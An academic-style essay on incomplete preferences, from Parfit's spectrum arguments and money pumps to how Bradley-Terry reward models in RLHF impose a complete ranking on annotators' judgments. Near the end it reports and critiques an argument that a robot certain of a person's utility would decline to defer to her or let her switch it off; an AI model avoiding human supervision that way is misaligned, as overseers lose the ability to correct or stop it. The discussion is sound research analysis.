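Derek Parfit compared populations without adding up any totals. He began with ten billion people who have excellent lives. A much larger population with slightly less good lives seems better, and a still larger one with slightly less good lives than that seems better again. After enough steps, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Since "better than" is transitive, this population is better than the first, a result Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

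Arguments like this are called spectrum arguments. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, think they show that "better than" is not transitive. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, looks for a less drastic answer. His main example begins with an ecstatic pleasure that lasts a few hours. Each later pleasure is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts twice as long, and seems better, yet the last is barely noticeable.

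Thomas invents a relation to show that vagueness can produce such a puzzle. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. Suppose that intensity falls one point at a time from 100 to 10, and that any whole number from 61 to 80 is an admissible cutoff for "ecstatic". If the cutoff is 70, the pleasure at 69 does not outdo the pleasure at 70, because it isn't ecstatic at all. Every other pleasure in the series outdoes the one before it. So each step fails on at most one of the twenty sharpenings, but the last pleasure does not outdo the first on any of them.

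Such steps are what Thomas calls nearly true, which explains why we find each one convincing. We can safely rely on a few nearly true steps, but their small failures add up over a long series. If "better than" behaves like "outdoes", we can reject the conclusion of a spectrum argument and keep transitivity.

Parfit and Rachels objected that a sorites argument relies on steps that make no difference, such as one more pound, whereas each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to be an improvement. Thomas replies that the steps in his example are also supposed to be improvements, yet the puzzle plainly comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic". He also shows how to turn any spectrum argument into a sorites. A lower intensity counts as "super" if, for every pleasure at the top intensity, some pleasure at the lower one is better. The first intensity below the top seems to be super, and if one intensity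 is super, the next one down seems to be too, but the lowest is not.

Temkin objects that the series runs in the wrong direction. In a sorites for "tall", the people get shorter, but here the pleasures get better until one is suddenly not better than the first. On Thomas's view, only the set of sharpenings on which a pleasure is better than the first has to shrink, and it can do so gradually even though no pleasure is definitely worse than the one before.

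Defenders of parity block the argument by claiming that two neighbouring populations somewhere in the series are on a par, so not every step is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this parity must persist however large the second population becomes, because otherwise a large enough increase would make the second population better. Chang concedes that parity doesn't usually persist like this, since a high enough salary can make one of two careers better, but she thinks it may persist in these series.

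Thomas thinks vagueness complements this answer. If two neighbouring pleasures are only on a par, parity alone doesn't explain why the longer one seems better rather than the shorter one. But if it is vague where in the series parity occurs, it can be nearly true at every step that the longer pleasure is better, even though some step leads only to parity. He acknowledges that Hájek and Rabinowicz's notion of "almost better" might explain the same thing without vagueness. His argument leaves open which spectrum arguments vagueness defuses.

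### Where the neutral level can lie

Broome's formula breaks the chain of populations in a similar way. A population of *n* people who all have wellbeing *q* is worth *n*(*q* − *c*). While *q* is above *c*, a large enough increase in numbers makes up for a small fall in wellbeing. Once *q* falls below *c*, adding people lowers the total. The point where this happens is vague because *c* is vague.

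But if *c* may be as low as 0, there is a sharpening on which the chain never breaks, since all the lives in it are above 0. The Repugnant Conclusion is then indeterminate. To make it definitely false, we could raise the lowest admissible *c* to 2. A life at 1 would then be worth living, but adding it would definitely make the world worse. Adding one person at −10 would be definitely better than adding thirteen people at 1, because the totals are −12 and −13 when *c* is 2, and the gap widens as *c* rises. Critics call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

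Bykvist (2007) notes that the sadistic conclusion is worst if the neutral level *c* is that of a fairly good life, but that lowering *c* makes the Repugnant Conclusion more troublesome. Broome responds by leaving the level vague. If *c* ranges from 0 to 10, neither conclusion is definitely true or definitely false, but many people will think that both should be definitely false.

Rabinowicz suggests another solution. A whole range of lives may be neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, and the neutral range may consist of exactly these lives. Every life worth living then makes the world better, so adding bad lives can never be better than adding good ones. He also thinks this avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a substantial zone separates even the most modest life worth living from the bad ones. But if the zone runs from 0 to 10, then for any number of excellent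 lives, enough lives at 10.1 are still definitely better, because each adds at least 0.1 to the total at every admissible *c*. His solution works only if a life just above the zone is good enough for this result not to be repugnant.

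## Choosing and acting with an incomplete ordering

A planner who can't say whether a safer road would make the world better, because it will change who is born, must still either build it or not. Blume, Easley and Halpern point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) that people have often defended completeness on the ground that "people, in the end, make choices". On this view, a student who chooses medicine over philosophy must have ranked medicine at least as high.

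### Taking an option without ranking it

We could define one career as at least as good as another in her eyes whenever she doesn't prefer the other. Savage worked with a relation like this, which he read as "is not preferred to". This relation is complete, because she can't prefer each of two careers to the other. But in a hard case it isn't transitive. She doesn't prefer better-paid medicine (M+) to philosophy, or philosophy to medicine (M), yet she does prefer M+ to M.

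Her choices are also poor evidence of a ranking, because she might choose medicine on Monday and philosophy on Tuesday without having changed her mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to a machine that infers her preferences from her choices.

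Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. If the student can choose among M, M+ and philosophy, then M+ and philosophy are both maximal and nothing is optimal. Sen illustrated the difference with the donkey that starved between two haystacks. Even if the donkey can't rank the haystacks, eating from either is better than starving, so it should eat from one of them.

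A finite list always contains a maximal option, as Weymark noted. We can start anywhere and keep moving to a better option until none is better, and transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational choice requires neither completeness nor full transitivity. It is enough that no cycle of "at least as good" preferences includes a strict preference.

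Maximality may allow too much if hard cases are vague. Option D, which scored 4.9 on both values, was unranked against both A and B, so it is maximal among the three. But at every admissible weight, either A or B has a higher total. So D is definitely not the best of the three, although neither A nor B is definitely better than it. Elson's liberal rule, which permits whatever is best on at least one sharpening, excludes D. A follower of Raz denies that either A or B is better than D, and so has no such reason to exclude it.

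### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A single choice between maximal options does no harm, but a series can, as it did for Sartre's young man. Gustafsson (2022) uses such series in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that rational preferences must be complete. In his simplest case, which has two steps, A+ is slightly better than A, and B is unranked against both.

1. You have A+. You can keep it, or give it up and go to step 2.
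2. You can take B or A.

You don't prefer A+ to B, so it may seem permissible to go to step 2. You don't prefer B to A either, so it seems permissible to take A once you are there. But if you do both, you end up with A when you could have kept A+.

This is an unreliable way to make money from you, because you might take B. You can also protect yourself by looking ahead. Giving up A+ could leave you with A, which is worse, and can't get you anything better than A+, so you should keep A+. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires this precaution, and he builds a longer series in which the precaution leads to a loss. The version below uses invented medical salaries, in thousands of dollars. Every medical job in it is unranked against both philosophy jobs.

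| Step | If the student accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine at 89 | She goes to step 2 |
| 2 | Medicine at 88 | She goes to step 3 |
| 3 | Philosophy at full pay | She goes to step 4 |
| 4 | Medicine at 90 | Philosophy at reduced pay |

She reasons backwards from the end.

1. At step 4, she might take either job.
2. At step 3, declining could therefore leave her with philosophy at reduced pay, and couldn't get her anything better than philosophy at full pay. So she would accept.
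3. At step 2, she is in effect choosing between medicine at 88 and philosophy at full pay, and she might take either.
4. At step 1, declining could leave her with medicine at 88, and couldn't get her anything better than medicine at 89. So she accepts medicine at 89.

But she could have had medicine at 90 by declining three times and then accepting. With a complete ordering she would have ended up with either medicine at 90 or philosophy at full pay, whichever she ranked higher.

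On Gustafsson's view, a person can have complete preferences without having an opinion about every pair of careers in advance. She needs only a way to rank two careers when she compares them, just as a calculator needs only a method for adding numbers and doesn't store the sum of every pair.

### A rule that blocks the pump

The philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions and so are not theorems. One crucial assumption, which he thinks is probably false, is that agents won't follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, which its defenders call the Caprice Rule, you can't take A after giving up A+, so you take B at step 2 of the short series.

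In the longer series, the rule prevents the student from taking medicine at 88 once she has declined it at 89, and from taking philosophy at reduced pay once she has declined it at full pay. So if she declines the first offer, she will end up with philosophy at full pay or medicine at 90. But the rule doesn't require her to decline the first offer, since she hasn't turned anything down yet. She has to look ahead and see that declining could bring her something better than medicine at 89 and nothing worse.

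She also needs foresight to avoid missing gains. Suppose she has medicine at 90 and can exchange it for philosophy, then exchange philosophy for medicine at 91. If she keeps what she has, she never breaks the rule, but she misses a raise. A defender of the rule concedes this in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell.

Sami Petersen turns this foresight into a rule for comparing whole plans in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and favours those that were also acceptable earlier. Accepting medicine at 89 is a worse plan than declining three times and taking medicine at 90, so the student rejects it at the start. Petersen distinguishes agents whose preferences never force them into a sure loss from agents that also never accept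 one or pass up a sure gain. He derives conditions under which agents with incomplete preferences avoid such losses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses work of this kind to argue that rational agents need not behave as if they maximised expected utility.

### Why earlier choices should matter

Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available, and both rules violate this assumption. Suppose two students with the same preferences are each choosing between philosophy and medicine at 89, and one of them turned down medicine at 90 last week. Under the Caprice Rule, she has to take philosophy, while the other student may take either job. To Gustafsson, the lost offer is a sunk cost, and she has no reason to let it restrict her now.

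*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* replies that an agent can look at the whole tree, choose a route through it and remember the choice. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she should keep to the route when she could now leave it for something no worse.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the argument. Thornley observes that philosophers usually want to show that agents are rationally *required* to have complete preferences, whereas people who work on AI safety want to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* have them. The prediction depends only on whether an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid losing out, and an agent with a memory and a suitable rule could. The rule is harder to accept as an account of our reasons. Broome himself doesn't think the young man's first choice binds him the next day.

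Letting the past matter also makes choices harder to compute. We can normally solve a decision tree by working backwards from the end, treating each branch separately. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that this method, dynamic programming, is not valid when a choice may depend on other parts of the tree. He proposes ways of keeping to a plan that avoid money pumps and remain practical to compute. Maximizing expected utility can also be hard to compute. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Camara showed in 2022 that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical computation produces choices that satisfy the usual axioms.

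### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its ordering could do better by its own standards if it filled them. They don't claim that the gaps make it exploitable. They picture the agent as two subagents choosing pizza toppings, each with its own complete ranking and a veto over every trade.

Suppose the first subagent ranks three pizzas, from best to worst, A+, A, B, and the second ranks them B, A+, A. A fair coin determines whether they start with A and can swap it for B, or start with B and can swap it for A+. The first subagent vetoes the first swap and the second vetoes the second, so they end up with A half the time and B half the time. If they both give up their vetoes in advance, they get B half the time and A+ half the time, which both prefer. But they have then agreed to take B over A and A+ over B, which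 gives them a complete ordering of the three pizzas.

In the discussion of the post, a defender of the Caprice Rule replies that an agent who follows the rule doesn't veto such trades. The agent chooses at random between unranked options, so it already makes the shift from A to A+ that the agreement would bring. This reply is right for a series of trades like the money pump, but not for the coin example, where only one of the two swaps is ever offered and the agent has turned nothing down. The agent has four possible plans.

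| If it starts with A | If it starts with B | Result | Ordering that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Take A+ | A or A+, equally likely | A+, A, B |
| Take B | Take A+ | B or A+, equally likely | A+, B, A |
| Take B | Keep B | B | B, A+, A |
| Keep A | Keep B | A or B, equally likely | None that puts A+ above A |

Only the last plan is worse than another plan, and it is also the only one that doesn't fit any ordering with A+ above A. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it meets an unranked pair follows this plan a quarter of the time. Petersen's rule excludes the plan from the start. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the rule only makes the agent lose the gaps in its ordering at the first moment instead of gradually.

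The objection is fair for a single tree, but a plan for one tree doesn't commit the agent to an ordering for the next. It could follow the first plan this year and the third plan next year without judging A better or worse than B. The difficulty returns if the agent cares about both years together. On average, it would get B once over the two years, and the other time it would be equally likely to get A or A+. If it followed the second plan in both years, it would get B just as often on average, and would always get A+ when it didn't get B. The more choices an agent plans together, the closer it has to come to acting on one complete ordering, though it can still regard that ordering as one of several it might have used.

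### A dollar in one of two boxes

Risk creates a problem even for a single choice. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) imagines two closed boxes and two prizes, A and B, that you can't rank. A fair coin flip determined which prize is in which box, and someone has added a dollar to one of the boxes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Box with the dollar | B + $1 | A + $1 |

It seems obvious that you should take the box with the dollar, since each box gives you an even chance of either prize and only that one adds a dollar. But the choice is between A and B + $1 if the coin landed heads, and between B and A + $1 if it landed tails, and in both cases you prefer neither. So you know that you wouldn't prefer the box with the dollar if you could see inside both.

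The box with the dollar has the higher expected value at every admissible weight. Suppose that a fair coin is tossed, and that the plain box holds A on heads and B on tails, while the other box holds the reverse plus a dollar. Suppose also that A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 4.4 at one admissible weight, that these values are reversed at another, and that the dollar adds 0.1. At the first weight, the box with the dollar is worth 1.1 less than the plain box on heads and 1.3 more on tails. At the second, it is worth 1.3 more on heads and 1.1 less on tails. Its expected value is 5.1 at both weights, against 5 for the plain box. Comparing the boxes state by state does not reveal this advantage, because the box with the dollar is better only on tails at the first weight and only on heads at the second, so there is no state in which it is definitely better.

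Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the dollar without assuming that hard cases are vague. They first consider the idea that you may defer to your better-informed self, who would not prefer the box with the dollar. Suppose one gamble pays A + $1 on heads and A on tails, and another pays the same prizes with heads and tails swapped. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you certainly won't be once you know how the coin landed. So we can't always adopt the attitudes we expect to have later, and Francis and Gustafsson see no reason to make an exception for a lack of preference.

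Their positive argument uses an apple and an orange that you can't rank against each other, some poison that is worse than both, and three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison and one fruit have changed places. The states are equally likely and you can easily rank the fruit against the poison, so you should be indifferent to the change.
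2. By transitivity, you are indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth.
3. Both give you poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. This is the Sure-Thing Principle, which Savage made famous.
4. So you are indifferent between getting an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, and getting them the other way round.
5. If we add a dollar to both prizes in one of these gambles, it becomes better in each state. So you should prefer it to the other.

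The argument relies on probabilities alone only when one outcome is plainly better than the other. To resist it, someone who reasons state by state would have to claim that swapping an apple and poison between equally likely states makes a difference, or reject transitivity or the Sure-Thing Principle. The case for taking the dollar seems stronger than any of these replies, and Hare also favours taking it.

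### The dominance argument against incompleteness

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), later renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses a similar case to argue that no lives are incomparable. Let A be an artist's life, A+ a slightly better artist's life, and B a banker's life incomparable with both. A fair coin determines which lives Ann and Bo will have.

| | Heads | Tails |
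|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann has A, Bo has B | Ann has B, Bo has A |
| Second lottery | Both have A+ | Both have B |

The argument uses two principles. Negative Dominance states that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Personal Good states that one lottery is better overall than another if it gives someone better prospects and everyone else prospects at least as good, provided each person has the same chance of existing in both.

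1. If A and B are incomparable, changing one person's life from A to B produces an outcome incomparable with the original.
2. A small enough improvement doesn't remove the incomparability, so both outcomes of the second lottery are incomparable with both outcomes of the first.
3. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better.
4. The first lottery gives each person an even chance of A or B, and the second gives each an even chance of A+ or B.
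5. By Personal Good, the second lottery is better, which contradicts step 3.

One possible objection to step 2 is that two A+ lives are better than one A and one B, because one person gains and the other is no worse off. This objection relies on the "not worse" rule that Hedden criticised and that Tarsney and colleagues reject because it leads to cycles.

If B stands for never existing, the same proof counts against a neutral range in which adding a person makes the new world incomparable with the old one. The proof also works with groups of people in place of Ann and Bo, so it applies to theories on which outcomes are incomparable because equality and total wellbeing have no exact rate of exchange.

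Tarsney and colleagues admit that their two principles conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when those outcomes are completely ordered, so at least one principle is probably not true in general. They also acknowledge that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's.

Some egalitarians reject Personal Good. Suppose one lottery gives both people 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while another uses the coin to choose which person gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Personal Good favours the second lottery, though only the first guarantees equality. But this objection does not depend on gaps in the ordering, and someone who believes in incomparability has a more direct reason to reject Negative Dominance.

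Francis and Gustafsson give that reason through a choice between two job offers. The first pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The second gives you an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value both money and holidays in proportion to their amount, you would presumably prefer the first offer, even if you couldn't rank it against either possible result of the second. The preference makes sense because the first offer does better on everything you care about. Negative Dominance forbids it because the principle depends only on how outcomes rank overall, not on the considerations behind those rankings.

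Harvey Lederman takes the other side in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). He proves that, if preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes are incomplete, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, the condition on mixed lotteries that we need to represent a ranking by a set of utility functions. He suggests looking for a decision theory that allows incomplete preferences and keeps Negative Dominance but gives up independence. Followers of Raz may like this, since they think that an unranked outcome is simply not better. But giving up independence wouldn't answer the argument about Ann and Bo, which doesn't assume it.

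Someone who thinks that hard cases are vague can give up Negative Dominance without losing much. Tarsney and colleagues describe a weaker principle: on every admissible completion of the ordering, the better lottery must have some outcome that is better than some outcome of the other. The second lottery passes this test. On completions where A is at least as good as B, two A+ lives are better than one A and one B, and on completions where B is better than A, two B lives are better. So the second lottery definitely offers a chance of something better, although it is indeterminate whether that chance comes with heads or with tails. The dominance argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Raz's and Chang's views than to Broome's.

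### Ways to settle an unranked choice

The student still has to choose a career. She can pick one of the maximal options, as we pick one of several identical tins from a shelf. Picking one doesn't commit her to any ranking of them, but if she faces a series of such choices, she needs to remember her earlier choices or plan ahead to avoid ending up with something definitely worse than she could have had.

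Tossing a coin doesn't commit her to a ranking either. If she would still toss between medicine and philosophy after a small pay rise in medicine, she isn't treating the two careers as equally good. But separate tosses can combine badly, as they did for the agent with the pizzas. She could instead use a single toss to select one admissible weight and apply it in every later choice. This avoids the bad combinations because she has adopted a complete ordering for as long as she keeps to that weight.

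Fixing a weight directly has the same effect. If she gives security and intellectual interest a weight of one half each to choose between two careers, she also ranks every other pair of careers she can score. She must then say that any pay rise that adds to the security score, however small, would have decided her choice.

If someone choosing between two careers always follows the same adviser, and the adviser has a complete ranking, she acts on that ranking even if she doesn't share it. If the adviser's ranking has gaps too, the adviser may be unable to rank the careers either. Waiting leaves her own ranking incomplete, but it is also an option with a value, and it may be worse than either career.

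She can also think for longer. This may narrow the range of weights she finds acceptable, but it will give her a complete ordering only if it leaves a single weight. If the careers are incomparable, more thought may show her that they are, but it will not show that one is better.

A health authority has less freedom than the student. If it chose arbitrarily or tossed a coin for each patient, people with the same illness would receive different treatments for no reason they could accept. Fairness is a reason to fix and publish a weight, even if several others would have been just as defensible. The authority can revise the weight when it sets the next budget.

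## How reward models impose a complete order on human judgments

A health authority that fixes and publishes a weight knows how it has closed the gaps in its ordering. Developers of AI systems often close such gaps without choosing a weight, because the usual way of training a system on human judgments turns those judgments into scores. Most of these systems are large language models, which write responses to users' requests, or prompts. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and on examples of good answers, then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

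### From comparisons to scores

This last stage has three steps.

1. Developers show people, known as annotators, a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better.
2. They fit a reward model to the answers, so that it gives every response a single score.
3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before.

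*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred this second answer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the scores of two responses,

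the chance that an annotator prefers *x* to *y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))).

The probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is modelled as the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 90 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' answers as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. It can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

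The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent answers, but because it gives each response a single score, it ranks every pair, even pairs that no annotator could rank. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

Reward models that give each answer a single score are still common in 2026. Liu and colleagues call the method the standard framework, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains its reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers have proposed many variants, but Koriyama and Liang (2026) observe in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that these are still designed to reduce comparisons to one score. Theirs is one of several groups that instead work directly from the pairwise preferences. These academic papers don't establish how any particular laboratory trains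 its newest models. For some tasks, such as mathematics, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for advice about careers.

### Three comparisons that no scores fit

Suppose someone asks a language model whether to leave a secure job to study philosophy. Response A sets out the financial risks, and response B asks what the person wants from life. Response A+ is A with one muddled sentence clarified. Annotators have to pick one response from each pair. Their choices follow the pattern of the small-improvement test: they split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but 90 per cent of them prefer A+ to A.

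No scores fit all three results. The even splits require A and A+ to have the same score as B, but A+ winning 90 per cent of the time against A requires its score to be about 2.2 higher. Collecting more labels would only confirm the conflict. If the dataset contains the same number of comparisons of each kind, the best fit gives scores of about −0.58 for A, 0 for B, and 0.58 for A+.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the reward model |
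|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ against B | 50% | 64% |
| B against A | 50% | 64% |

The best fit weakens the annotators' one clear judgment, turns two even splits into moderate preferences, and places B exactly halfway between A and A+. The clear judgment is equally compatible with putting B first or last, but the scores don't reflect those alternatives.

The gaps between the scores depend partly on how many comparisons of each pair the developers happened to collect. If they collected ten times as many comparisons of A+ with A as of each other pair, the best-fitting scores would be about −0.98 for A, 0 for B and 0.98 for A+. The model would then predict that A+ beats B 73 per cent of the time, although the annotators still split evenly between those two.

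The third step can magnify the error. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(*βr*), then rescales the results to add up to one. A larger *β* means that training follows the scores more closely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when *β* is large, even a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability from one response to another. If *β* is 5 in the example, and A and B were equally likely before training, B becomes about 18 times as likely as A, even though half of the annotators preferred A.

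### What an even split can mean

Annotators might split evenly between A and B because the two are equally good. One may be better, but the annotators make so many mistakes that their answers are close to random. Each annotator may find the responses incomparable, or find it indeterminate which is better, and pick one only because the form requires an answer. Or half may firmly prefer A and half B. The same labels lead to the same scores in all these cases, but asking the annotators further questions would often distinguish them.

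| Cause of the even split | The same annotator answers again | Annotators get more time and information | A+ replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Might give either answer | Still no preference | A+ wins clearly |
| Noise | Might give either answer | The better response gains ground | Depends on how hard A+ and B are to judge |
| Incomparability or indeterminacy | Might give either answer | Usually still no preference | Still roughly even |
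| Disagreement | Usually gives the same answer | Usually the same answers | Still roughly even |

Much of the technical work assumes the second cause. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), for example, estimates each worker's reliability along with the scores. This is sensible if some workers click at random. But if most workers prefer A, one who firmly prefers B for good reasons may look unreliable too. An older model that the paper discusses treats each worker as partly following the common scores and partly following their exact reverse, so it still assumes that common scores exist.

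As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes, people are more likely to make mistakes when two options are close in value, and the usual Bradley-Terry model captures this. But closeness isn't the only thing that makes a comparison hard. Annotators can easily see that A+ is slightly better than A because everything else is the same. Because they agree, the model gives A+ a much higher score. It gives A and B equal scores because annotators split over them, even though the two responses may be good in very different ways.

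When labels are evenly split, one comparison from each annotator often isn't enough to show why. Halpern and colleagues explain that a population in which everyone is indifferent can produce the same labels as one with two strongly opposed halves. They report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they prefer one response.

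### Ties and discarded pairs

Developers could let annotators answer that neither response is better, but data with such answers is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model, but lacked suitable human labels for testing because they are expensive and slow to collect.

When annotators do record ties, developers often throw those pairs away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested whether those pairs could be useful in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In translation and summarization experiments, adding tied pairs to the ordinary method worsened performance. Two modified versions, which also estimate how likely a tie is, used the same pairs without this loss and made the trained system more accurate at telling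 ties from clear preferences.

This works well when the tied responses really are about equally good. But in both modified versions, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, so training treats each tie as evidence that the scores are close. If annotators declared B tied with both A and A+, the fit would pull the scores of A and A+ towards each other, just as the even splits did. Counting a tie as half a win for each side has the same effect. Annotators who can't rank two responses therefore need an answer that training doesn't treat as evidence that the two are equal.

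Even if the developers discard every comparison that involves B and keep only the 90 per cent preference for A+ over A, B still gets a score and a place in the ranking. With a very small penalty on large scores, the best fit is about −1.1 for A, 0 for B and 1.1 for A+. The model then predicts that A+ beats B 75 per cent of the time, although the data contain no comparisons between them. In a real reward model, B's score would also depend on how much B resembles responses to other prompts.

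Developers lose similar information when they ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. A vote of 51 to 49 then produces the same label as a vote of 99 to 1. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use such labels.

### A rational person who looks unreliable

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices between incomparable options make a rational person look less than fully rational. In the proof, they model her as having two utility functions and no fixed weight for combining them. Each time she must choose, she draws a weight at random from around a typical value and picks the option with the higher weighted total. Her choices then look approximately like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors, except that the size of the errors varies from one pair of options to another.

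In the earlier example, A scores (8, 2), B scores (2, 8) and A+ scores (8.5, 2.5). Suppose her weight on the first value averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

- She prefers A to B whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half of the time.
- She prefers A+ to B whenever the weight is above about 0.46, which is 66 per cent of the time.
- She prefers A+ to A every time, because it is better on both values.

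The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce this. If A and B have the same score, the model predicts that A+ will beat A exactly as often as it beats B. A learner that assumes a single scale will therefore treat some of her choices as careless errors, even though she never chooses an option that is worse on both values. The derivation uses this way of drawing weights, but Benavoli and colleagues cite other models of human choice that have a similar effect.

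Benavoli and colleagues then ask what a robot should do with what it learns from a person. It can act on its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to her and let her switch it off. If it knows her utility function for certain and she makes errors, deferring is never its best action, because she might reject a good proposal. So a rational person whose answers are forced could end up with a robot that avoids her supervision. If the model lets her report that options are incomparable, and the robot compares actions by several utilities, no action is better than deferring to her, provided she is rational. They conclude that the current procedure for aligning AI systems is "flawed from the start".

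Their argument about labels is convincing and doesn't depend on the game with the robot. The conclusion about supervision is weaker because it requires the robot to be certain about what she wants. An uncertain robot can have good reason to defer even to someone who makes mistakes. Allowing incomparability also doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. If no action is better than deferring, deferring is maximal, but other actions may be maximal too, and the robot then needs another rule to choose among them.

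### Disagreement and the Borda count

If annotators firmly disagree, fitting one score to all their answers amounts to holding an election. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator was. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response would win against the alternatives. As a voting rule, Borda count gives each candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

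At the best fit, each response's average predicted share of wins equals its actual share, because otherwise a small change in its score would make the labels more probable. In the worked example, A+ wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with A and 50 per cent of those with B, an average of 70. The predictions of 76 and 64 per cent also average 70. B's average is 50 and A's is 30. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given rival, so the order of the scores must match the order of these averages. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

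The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose five people rank three colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three people put blue first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for widely acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support, and note the old complaint that the method favours bland options.

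The winner also depends on which alternatives are available. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. If we keep green and add three near-copies of blue, each blue option wins 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and red wins 52 per cent, so blue comes first again. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases developers sample can change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to give near-copies less weight, but someone must decide when two responses count as similar.

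Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students about going to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information, while 20 users each gain 20. The net gain is 320 units, but a response that mentions the grants loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with one that doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method relying only on such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

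Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a conflict between values rather than between groups of people. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful, and others which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both, then tested the models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

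| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The third model had to trade helpfulness against harmlessness at some rate, but nobody had chosen it. The rate came from the mixture of labels and how training fitted them. A variant that estimates a spread of scores for each response could detect that the combined data mixed two standards.

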